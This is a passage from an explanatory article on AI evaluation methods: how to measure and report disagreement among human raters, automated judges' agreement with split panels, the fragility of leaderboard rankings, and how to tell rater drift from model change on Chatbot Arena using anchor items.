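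Each sum in the last formula is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Some researchers use the KL divergence between the ratings and the prediction directly, Σ p_c log₂(p_c/q_c), but it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that even one person chose. Comparing each with their midpoint avoids this.

Suppose 20 raters judge two replies, and an automated judge predicts that 95% of people will accept each of them.

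| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 11 accept, 9 reject | 19 accept, 1 rejects |
| Judge's prediction | 95% accept | 95% accept |
| Judge matches the majority label | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy of the human ratings | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.41 | 0 |

The judge's accuracy is 100%, although its prediction of how people will react to reply 1 is far off. Another judge that predicted 45% acceptance for reply 1 would get the majority label wrong, but its total variation would be only 0.10. The second prediction is more useful for anyone who wants to know how users will respond.

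Small panels inflate these distances. If 55% of a large pool would accept a reply and a judge predicts exactly 55%, its total variation distance from the panel's ratings will still average about 0.09 with 20 raters and 0.25 with three. A report should therefore give the number of raters alongside any distance and compare judges on the same panels.

Entropy and total variation don't measure how far apart scores are. Five 1s and five 5s have the same entropy as five 3s and five 4s, so a report on scores should also give the standard deviation.

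A model that predicts the most common human answer may not predict how much people disagree. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) treats both human and model judgments of emotion as distributions and proposes ways to narrow the gap between them. It cites earlier work in which models were generally poor at predicting human disagreement. But *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models can reflect disagreement to some extent when they have a way to express doubt. Three people answered questions about court opinions, and models could answer "unknown / hard to say". The models were less certain on questions where the people agreed less.

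### Reward models that can't represent a split

Merged ratings also affect the models trained on them. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of split preferences, then tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs of replies that divided raters from pairs on which raters agreed.

The standard design, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each reply a single reward, r. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is then

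1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, which could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the raters strongly prefer each reply. The researchers built two alternatives. One predicts a mean and a variance for each reply's reward, so a divisive reply can have a high variance. The other predicts what share of raters will give each score from 1 to 5, and treats a reply as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely.

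They trained these models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from a small Llama 3 model, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. In the table, accuracy is how often the model gives the higher reward to the reply a rater preferred. Detection is the chance that the model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which raters agreed, so guessing would score 0.5.

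| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Single reward, every rating | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Share of each score | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The single-reward models did slightly worse than guessing at finding divisive pairs, even when they learned from every rating. Keeping the individual ratings is therefore not enough if the model cannot represent their spread. Predicting a variance improved detection without reducing accuracy. Still, the best detection score, 0.648, means the model gets about one comparison in three wrong. That may be good enough to choose which items need more raters, but not to replace the raters.

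### Judges that pick a winner anyway

Zhang and colleagues also had an automated judge compare pairs of replies, using a prompt from Chatbot Arena's researchers, and counted how often it chose a winner instead of a tie.

| Human raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Had significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

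The judge was about as likely to name a winner when people were sharply divided as when they agreed. The researchers argue that it should declare a tie when people are divided. A tie would stop the judge from penalising either reply, but it would make disagreement look like indifference. Predicting the share of people who prefer each reply would be more informative.

On divided items, when one reply complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. When both replies refused, it favoured those that suggested a solution or professional help over those that simply said the model couldn't comply. When requests were unclear, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to replies that asked what the user meant. A model that asks for clarification will therefore lose points, even though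 many users may prefer to be asked.

Zhang and colleagues then used their reward model to search for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive, 21 had some replies that complied and others that refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying reply every time. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks.

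Removing contested items would make the scores easier to interpret but would also discard evidence about many ordinary requests. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* found that, on every criterion in three existing benchmarks, more than a third of items had only partial or low consensus. It seems better to keep contested items and report results on them separately.

### Judge–human agreement where people split

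Separate results are useful because a judge's overall agreement with people depends on how many contested items the test contains. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) grouped model outputs by how closely three experts had agreed on a score from 1 to 5 in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, a study of how scoring instructions affect automated judges. They measured agreement between the judges and the experts with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a judge and the experts rank all the outputs the same way and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

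| Experts' scores | Share of outputs | Tau for GPT-4o | Tau for Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 25.9% | 0.792 | 0.730 |
| Two the same | 53.3% | 0.559 | 0.533 |
| All different | 20.9% | 0.220 | 0.083 |

Results for school students' essays were less consistent. On one essay question, GPT-4o's tau was 0.687 where two human raters agreed and 0.525 where they differed. The gap was small on a second question and almost absent on a third (0.450 and 0.454). Huynh and colleagues suggest that the third question differs because its final score is the average of two raters' scores, which softens their disagreement.

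A low tau on split items may reflect disagreement among the human raters rather than a fault in the judge. If three experts give a reply a 1, a 3 and a 5, their average is a poor estimate of how other experts would score it, so even another expert would match it less well. Judge–human agreement should therefore be compared with human–human agreement on the same items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, human agreement rose from 0.47 on turns where only two of five labels matched to 0.69 where three or four did. The judge's agreement with the winning score rose only from 0.34 to 0.38, so the gap between the judge and the humans was wider on turns where more labels matched.

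*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* made a similar comparison for summaries of computer code. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people significantly less than people agreed with each other, both overall and on the items with high consensus, where human disagreement can't explain the gap.

### When a rater could defend two answers

Some disagreement arises because the rating form allows only one answer. A comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a rater who sees both readings still has to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. They propose asking raters to mark every answer they could defend, and they call those answers a response set.

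Suppose 100 raters judge whether a comment is toxic, and 40 say yes and 60 say no. If all 60 are sure it isn't toxic, 40% of raters would accept "toxic". If 30 of the 60 would also have accepted "toxic", 70% would. A moderator who removes comments that at least half of raters could call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the votes are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single answers aren't enough to work out all the answers raters would accept, unless the form has an option for every combination of acceptable answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose when both yes and no fit.

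To see how much this affects the choice of a judge, they tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. They asked each model ten times per item, both for a single answer and for a response set. They then used various agreement measures to select the best judge, and checked how well the selected judge could decide which items to filter out and estimate how common a property is.

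The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When they judged a summary's fluency and gave the negative answer, they would also have accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. Such differences can mislead anyone choosing a judge. On toxicity, the standard method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. When the models were measured against response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

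The human side of this comparison is partly hypothetical. The datasets contained only single answers from people, so the researchers had to assume how often those who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of rates based on the models' behaviour, each time applying the same rate to every item in a task. The 30% therefore shows how large the error can be rather than its usual size. The judges in this experiment, and in those by Zhang and Huynh, are also well behind today's best models, so the sizes of the effects may have changed, although even a better model can't recover information that the rating form didn't collect.

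The remedy requires fairly little extra data. Collecting both single answers and response sets for only 100 items was enough to estimate the link between them, and judges selected with this estimate did almost as well as those selected with complete response sets. When only single answers were available, KL divergence from the human shares to the judge's predictions was often the best measure. It came close to the response-set method as long as people would have accepted the other answer less than about 20–30% of the time.

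### What a report should contain

The table shows the main parts of a report, with entries from an invented study in which 20 people judged each of 200 replies.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Raters, date and question | 20 British adults, March 2026: "Is this reply acceptable?" |
| Ratings for each item | Reply 1: 11 accept, 9 reject, 0 unsure |
| Share of split items | On 34 of 200 replies, at least 30% of raters took the less common view |
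| Results by group, with counts | Reply 1: under 40, 8 of 10 accept; 40 and over, 3 of 10 accept |
| The minority's reasons | Six of the nine who rejected reply 1 said it should have mentioned seeing a doctor |
| Individual ratings | One row per rating, with a random code for each rater |

Even a study of an automated judge needs to describe its human raters, because the judge's agreement with humans can depend heavily on who they are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with the two panels that had scored the 1,600 summaries in SummEval. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' scores, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average was reliable, and the experts' scores predicted it no better than the judge's did, so the crowdworkers were apparently responding to something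 else in the summaries.

The share of split items depends on the threshold and the size of the panel. If 10% of a pool dislikes a reply, a panel of ten will show at least 30% dissent about 7% of the time, and a panel of 20 about 1% of the time. The report should give the threshold and the panel size, and say how many of the split items remained contested after checks for slips and unclear instructions.

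Reporting counts by group helps keep readers from making too much of differences based on few raters. In the example, 8 of 10 younger raters accepted reply 1, compared with 3 of 10 older raters. Even for a gap this large, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.07, before any correction for testing the other 199 replies.

The minority's reasons show whether a developer could fix what they objected to. Nine raters who wanted the answer to suggest seeing a doctor are easier to satisfy than nine who think a chatbot should never discuss symptoms. The report should state how many people gave each reason, because readers can easily mistake one vivid comment for the view of all nine.

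Publishing individual ratings lets other researchers apply a different rule or look for a cause that the original team missed, but it can reveal who the raters are. Replacing names with random codes doesn't protect someone who is the only 70-year-old Korean-speaking nurse in the dataset. Sensible safeguards are to get raters' consent to publication, give ages in broad bands, merge or withhold very small groups, and check written reasons for names and personal details. If the ratings are too sensitive to publish, the team can release the counts for each item and give vetted researchers access to the rest.

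### Published examples

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models answer medical questions, includes individual physicians' judgments. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, covering 29,511 cases. In each case, physicians decided whether a reply met a written criterion, such as asking for more context when the user had left something out. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

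Physicians said that the criterion was met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering independently at that rate would disagree by chance in about 35% of cases. Corrected for this, their agreement was roughly 0.36. HealthBench also reports how often its automated grader agreed with physicians, which readers need to compare with how often physicians agreed with each other. Both ranged from 55% to 75%.

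The main weakness is that 94% of cases had only two physicians, so nearly every disagreement is a 1–1 tie with no majority. Many contested cases must also look unanimous, because two people drawn from a pool that divides 70–30 will agree 58% of the time. The 22.5% figure is the share of cases on which these particular physicians split, so it doesn't measure how many cases would divide the profession.

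Because individual judgments were published under anonymous codes, Borgohain and Mariathas could show that physicians' differing leniency explained only 2.4% of the variance in the judgments. They also found that disagreement was about twice as common when a prompt lacked information or was unclear (28%) as when it involved real medical uncertainty (13%).

OpenAI's public-input exercise involved many more people, but its report, *Collective alignment* (2025), gives less detail about how they differed. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agreed with the Spec.

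The 80% could reflect very different levels of agreement among the participants. If people split 80–20 on every pair of replies and the model always sided with the majority, it would agree with people 80% of the time, but two participants would agree with each other only 68% of the time. The model would also agree with people 80% of the time if the participants were unanimous and it was wrong on a fifth of the pairs. OpenAI reports that the gaps were largest for political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. It released the data but left disagreement among participants to future research.

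*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up released that January, provides some 15,000 criteria for good replies to 986 of the prompts. Participants rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, such as giving arguments on both sides and taking a clear, one-sided stance in reply to a question about universal basic income. A shorter core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

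Hitzig and colleagues also publish the rule that turns the full list into a score, so readers can examine its effects. A criterion's weight is its mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average (10 × 1 = 5 × 2). If half the raters give a criterion 10 and half give it −10, its mean is 0 and it adds nothing to the score, although it may be the most contested criterion.

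The team tested the scores on new replies to 140 prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, but the scores matched the combined ranking of all participants on about 75% of pairs. Reporting only the second figure would overstate how well the criteria describe an individual's preferences.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Leaderboards merge even more opinions, since thousands of votes become one ordered list. Many use the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score for each model in place of a reward for each reply. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the model in first place. (This is a different team from the one that studied product proposals.)

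Because trying every possible set of votes would take too long, the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would have the same effect.

| Votes | Total | Removed to change first place | Share |
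|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, automated judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena, people | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, people | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, automated judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4. In the two decisive votes, one of them had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote moves the scores roughly in proportion to how surprising the result is. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it (0.95 against 0.05).

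Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions. The size of the lead probably matters too, since the study found that close pairs were easier to reverse and MT-Bench compared only six models. Removing three votes can reverse a lead of 501 to 499, while reversing a lead of 560 to 440 requires removing 121.

The result shows that first place on Chatbot Arena meant very little when two models were this close. It doesn't show that the votes are worthless, because the researchers removed the most damaging votes on purpose, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. Nor does it justify deleting the upsets. Another language model judged both votes untypical of what users would prefer, but the voters may have had good reasons, and nobody can check with only one vote per prompt. A leaderboard should give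 models this close a shared rank and report the confidence interval for the gap and the number of votes that would reverse it.

### When a decision needs one number

One objection to reporting this much detail is that someone still has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model or block a reply, and the distribution of ratings doesn't settle it.

That is true, but a count doesn't settle it either until someone chooses a rule. Three plausible rules give different results for the replies in the earlier example.

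| Rule | Reply 1 (11–9) | Reply 2 (19–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow if more than half accept | Allow | Allow |
| Allow if no more than a quarter reject | Block | Allow |
| Allow if nobody rejects | Block | Block |

Averages and majority labels also apply a rule for resolving disagreement, but readers may not notice it. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the people who use the ratings should set the threshold, because they know the consequences of a mistake. A children's app might reasonably block replies that a tenth of raters reject, while a tool for novelists might block only those that a majority reject.

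A rule for accepting replies should depend on the share of raters who reject a reply, not the number. If 5% of a pool would reject a reply, a panel of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one person who rejects it, and a panel of 100 has a 99% chance. The rule "allow if nobody rejects" would therefore block almost every reply if enough raters were recruited.

The decision doesn't have to follow the raters' views. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that its public-input exercise suggested, deferred others and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers also considered risks that participants judging single replies could not see, such as large-scale political manipulation. A developer can defend overruling the raters if it reports that it did so and explains why.

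The record of a decision can be short, such as "Reply 1: allowed, 11–9, simple majority, rule chosen before rating." Anyone who thinks a quarter of raters should be able to block a reply can see that this one would fail. If the developer later adopts that stricter rule, it can apply the rule to the old counts without asking anyone to rate the replies again.

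## Telling a change in raters from a change in models

Old ratings are useful only while they still describe what people think. A reply that 11 of 20 people accepted in March 2026 might be accepted by 15 or only 5 a year later, even though its text is the same. Consensus drift is a change over time in people's shared judgment of items that have not changed. When a model's ratings fall, an analyst has to find out whether the model got worse or something else changed.

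### Agreement can hide a reversal

Suppose 20 raters judge the same saved reply in three successive years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept–reject | 16–4 | 10–10 | 4–16 |
| Share who accept | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Pairs of raters who agree | 126 of 190 (0.66) | 90 of 190 (0.47) | 126 of 190 (0.66) |
| Entropy | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 |

Most raters now reject a reply that most of them used to accept, but someone who tracked only agreement would report a dip and a full recovery. Agreement and entropy don't show this reversal because they don't depend on which answer is more common. Any study that runs for more than one period should therefore also report the share of each answer.

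The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the same people rate each year. With 20 new people each year, the drop from 16 acceptances to 10 could easily be chance (p = 0.10 by Fisher's exact test). The evidence is stronger if the same 20 people rated both times, and six switched from accept to reject while none switched the other way. McNemar's test, which counts only the people who changed their answer, then gives p = 0.03. By year 3, at least 12 members of a fixed panel must have changed their minds, whereas with new people each year it is possible that nobody did.

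### What can change, and how to isolate it

| What changes | Example | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A provider updates the model behind an unchanged name | Use saved replies, or versions that the provider has fixed |
| The prompts | Users ask harder questions | Use the same prompts in each period |
| The interface | A new page shows replies in a different way | Assign raters at random to the old or new page for a while |
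| Who rates | Enthusiasts leave and sceptics join | Keep a stable panel, or compare each rater only with themselves |
| Each rater's standard | A reply that once impressed people now seems ordinary | Have the same people rate anchor items again |
| The meaning of the scale | Raters start to treat 4 out of 5 as a poor score | Ask a concrete question too, such as "Would you send this to a customer?" |

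Outside AI, ratings commonly rise without a matching rise in quality. Chen and colleagues cite a study of an online job market where average feedback scores rose sharply in this way.

A change in the ratings of anchor items shows that something other than the items has changed, but not what. If acceptance of saved replies falls from 80% to 68%, the raters may have become stricter, stricter people may have joined, or the page may look different. An analyst can rule out the last two by keeping the page the same and comparing each rater's judgments with that rater's earlier ones.

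An anchor can be a saved reply or a model that never changes. A saved reply is stricter, because a fixed model still receives new prompts, and it lasts longer, because providers eventually retire their models. Anchors should vary in quality, because nearly everyone will keep accepting an excellent reply even if standards rise. If the new replies improve every year, the anchors may score lower because raters see them next to better ones, so it helps to have some raters judge the anchors among old replies.

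A stable panel still loses members, and those who stay may get better at spotting flaws through practice. Recruiting some new raters each year helps check for this practice effect. If this year's newcomers are also harsher on the anchors than earlier newcomers were, practice does not fully explain the harsher ratings.

#### Hidden repeats across sessions

Repeating an item after a short interval measures how consistent a rater is, but the direction of the changes indicates whether the rater has drifted. If ten answers change, five in each direction suggests noise, while ten in the same direction suggests drift.

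The repeats also have to span the period in question. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers judged whether 1,000 uses of "rather than" in scientific papers were annoying. Each unknowingly judged 80 items twice. One gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67, and few labels changed to or from "annoying".

The second researcher nevertheless called 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The repeats could not show why it rose between batches, because each was in the same batch as its original. Repeating some first-batch items in the second would have helped to show whether the researcher had become easier to annoy or the uses in the second batch were more annoying.

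#### Changes to the platform

*A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from LMArena (now Arena), describes a May 2025 interface change that let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that saw the winning reply from the previous round. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Counting them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the models were the same. The Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous reply had come from another Gemini model, so part of the change in scores came from the earlier replies the models were shown.

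The same analysis shows how a change in the way prompts are sorted can look like a change in what users ask for. The share of prompts that asked a model to follow detailed instructions seemed to drop, but LMArena traced most of the drop to a new language model that it had started using to sort prompts into categories. In a test, 89% of the prompts that the new model put in this category belonged there, compared with 57% for the old one.

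Scores can also change because the formula behind them changes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company changed the formula for its "steerability" score on 30 September 2026. The old score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Comparing scores from before and after that date requires recalculating the old ones with the new formula.

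### 1.26 million votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues combined several of these designs to test the common complaint that chatbots are getting worse. Some chatbots do change, and the researchers cite earlier work in which the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently. But people whose standards rise will make the same complaint about a model that hasn't changed.

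The researchers used Chatbot Arena's public log of votes. They kept only votes between two "frozen" models, their term for dated versions that providers publish as unchanging and open models with fixed weights. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024. Voting was blind, so a model's reputation could not affect the result.

#### Comparing each pair with itself

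The overall share of "both are bad" votes is a poor measure of raters' standards, because the mix of models keeps changing. Suppose a weak pair of models gets "both are bad" in 30% of its votes in spring and 35% in autumn, while a strong pair goes from 10% to 15%. If the weak pair gets 80% of all votes in spring but only 20% in autumn, the overall share falls from 26% to 19%, even though raters became harsher on both pairs.

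Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with the equation

both bad = α_pair + β × months + γ × prompt features + error.

The left side is 1 if the vote was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. Each pair has its own constant, α_pair, which accounts for how good its two models are, so the slope β measures only how votes on the same pair change over time. The researchers leave the prompt features out of the main estimate and add them later as a check.

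| Change per month, in percentage points | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One reply wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of the votes with a winner | +0.13 | 0.00 |

"Both are bad" made up 17.1% of these votes on average, so a rise of 1.71 points a month (standard error 0.18) is large. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

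The last row of the table helps to rule out carelessness. If voters had started clicking at random or become worse at telling replies apart, the stronger model's share of wins would have moved towards 50%. In 2024 it stayed at about two thirds. The 95% confidence interval for its total change that year runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023, when it fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, which had few votes, and recovered only partly.

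The direction of the change is much more certain than its speed. Few pairs stayed on the site for long, so the estimate links many short, overlapping records. Among pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was 1.10 points a month. Estimating each month separately gives a rise of 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024, or about 1.2 points a month.

Meanwhile, the models on the site improved. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, going from 19.4% to 20.6%, apparently because voters became stricter as the models improved.

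#### Prompts, serving and interface

Voters might also have pressed "both are bad" more often because their questions got harder, because companies ran the same models differently, or because the voting page changed. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation by restricting or adjusting the data.

| Votes included | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged models | 1.71 |
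| The same, adjusted for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Easy prompts in English, with one question and one reply | 1.30 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Pairs of open models | 2.12 |
| Pairs of models whose replies stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Compared only within periods between the 11 major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Compared only within periods between all 56 changes to the page | 1.03 |
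| Last week left out | 1.56 |

The rise appears in every row and in each of the seven most common languages. One language model assigned all the prompts' difficulty tags retroactively by the same criteria, so the tags don't have the problem LMArena later had with its categories.

The evidence on how companies ran the models is weaker. A model with fixed weights can still behave differently if a company changes its hidden instructions or the maximum length of its replies. The log records the length of each reply, and only 8 of the 40 models checked passed a strict test for steady length. The rise among pairs of those 8 was about a third smaller than in the full data. The two sets differ in models and months, so this gap is weak evidence, but some of the overall rise may come from changes in how companies ran the models.

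The two interface estimates, 1.03 and 2.61, are too far apart to show how fast the share rose. The share also jumped 8.7 points around 7 August 2024, when daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500. People's standards don't rise that much overnight, so a new group of voters or an unrecorded change to the site seems more likely. The estimate without that week (1.56) is therefore safer than the headline figure.

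#### The same voters and the newcomers

If the rise came only from a change in who voted, it would disappear when each voter's earlier votes are compared with their later ones. Among the 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, the within-voter rise was still 1.90 points a month. Among the few who judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, it was 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68.

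Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues looked at each voter's first recorded vote and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. By August 2024, a first vote was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote on the same pair in May 2023. These voters had no earlier votes on record, so experience on Arena can't easily explain their strictness. They may have developed higher standards by using chatbots elsewhere.

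The change does not seem to be a brief reaction to seeing a good model. The site chose which models each visitor saw, and voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher on the next pair.

#### What the votes can't settle

The "same voter" results rely on network addresses to identify people. Everyone in an office or a university may share one address, and somebody who moves or switches to a phone gets a new one. Some votes attributed to the same person will therefore come from two people, and some apparent newcomers will be old users. These errors make it harder to separate a change in individuals from a change in who votes, though they are very unlikely to account for the whole rise.

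The missing prompt text is a bigger gap. The log has tags for features such as complexity and creativity, but two prompts with the same tags can differ greatly in difficulty, and people may have learned which questions chatbots answer badly. The recorded features explain about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the unrecorded features were linked to time as strongly as the recorded ones, the two together would have to explain 23% to bring the trend to zero. That would be a lot for a single yes-or-no vote, but tags describe a prompt so crudely that the full text could explain several times more than they do.

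Even if the change is entirely in the raters, their standards may have risen, or they may be reading more closely and noticing errors they used to miss. Either change would make them reject replies they once accepted, so an analyst can't distinguish the two from the votes alone. The analyst could separate them by planting known errors in some replies. If raters find more of these errors than before, they are reading more closely, and if they find the same number but accept fewer replies, their standards have risen.

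Whether raters are reading more closely or applying higher standards matters to a developer. Closer reading would mean that the old ratings were too generous because people missed mistakes, whereas higher standards would mean that they were right for their time.

The votes also can't show that better models caused the change. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months. An experiment could test this by giving some people a strong model and others a weak one for a few weeks, then having everyone rate the same saved replies. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports some related evidence from an experiment in which people's opinion of a model improved more when it met their expectations. An increase of one standard deviation in how well it met them was associated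 with a gain of about half a standard deviation in their opinion. But this is a correlation, and people who have come to like a model may be more willing to say it met their expectations.

### After August 2024

The log ends in August 2024, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Later figures from Arena show the opposite trend. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) reports on a talk by Peter Gostev of Arena about votes between the top 25 models. The share of "both are bad" votes fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 12% after the first one, OpenAI's o1, and about 9% in early 2026. On expert software questions, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

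These figures don't contradict the earlier result, because the top 25 models of 2026 are not those of 2024. The share of rejections would have fallen if models improved after standards stopped rising, or if models improved faster than standards rose. Gostev says that users' prompts and expectations have both shifted, but the published figures don't measure either shift.

Repeating the fixed-pair analysis on newer votes would answer the question. LMArena's 2025 release of 140,000 conversations could fill one gap because it includes the full text of the prompts. But its votes cover only about three months, and the published list of main fields has a code for each conversation but not for each voter. A log with both prompt text and voter codes would allow a much better test than either dataset alone.

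### Correcting ratings with anchors

Suppose raters judge a chatbot's replies in 2025 and an updated version's replies in 2026, and also rate the same saved anchor replies in both years. An analyst can then subtract the change in the anchor ratings, which reflects drift in the raters, from the change in the chatbot's ratings.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor replies accepted | 80% | 68% | −12 points |
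| Chatbot's replies accepted (raw) | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
| Chatbot's replies accepted, by the 2025 standard (corrected) | 70% | 78% | +8 points |

Acceptance of the unchanged anchors fell by 12 points, so the correction adds 12 points to the chatbot's 2026 figure. The update looks like a step backwards in the raw figures but an improvement after the correction.

The corrected figure is less precise because it also includes the uncertainty in the anchor ratings. If each percentage comes from 400 independent ratings, the raw change has a standard error of 3.3 points and the corrected change has one of 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected improvement of 8 points runs from about −1 to 17. With only 100 anchor ratings a year, it runs from −6 to 22. Projects that rely on the correction should collect about as many ratings of the anchors as of the model.

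The correction also assumes that the drift affects all items equally. That can't be true near the ends of the scale, where a chatbot with 95% acceptance would be corrected to 107%. Applying the correction to the logarithm of the odds keeps the result below 100%. It gives 97% for that chatbot and 79% for the one in the table, close to the 78% from simple addition.

#### Testing the correction on Arena

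Chen and colleagues checked whether drift on some models predicts drift on others. They used 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes in "both are bad" votes from pairs without that model, then subtracted these changes from the model's own results.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise, and the average change was 1.40 points a month. A company tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse. After the correction, the average change was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

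This is good evidence that the correction works, but not that the raters caused the drift. Harder prompts or a new page would also affect all models at once, and the correction would remove those effects too. That is an advantage for someone who only wants to know whether one model got worse.

The LMArena leaderboard kept an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at a score of 1114 whenever it recalculated the rankings. Preferences determine only the gaps between models, so fixing one score gives the others a common reference point. It doesn't show whether people find any of the models acceptable. If voters turned against Mixtral's style, all the other scores would rise, even if nobody had changed their mind about those models.

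#### When there are too few anchors

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tried a small-scale anchor correction in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round had six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper, which was the same in both rounds. Between rounds, the team tuned its system for choosing AI ideas to match the first-round scores.

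The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. But the unchanged idea scored 0.44 points higher, so the corrected change was −0.16. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the tuning had brought no lasting gain.

The data are too uncertain for that. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in the unchanged idea's rating runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no drift to correct. The interval for the corrected change, from −0.77 to 0.45, includes a real gain as large as the raw one. With a single anchor per person, the correction can't distinguish no gain from a modest one.

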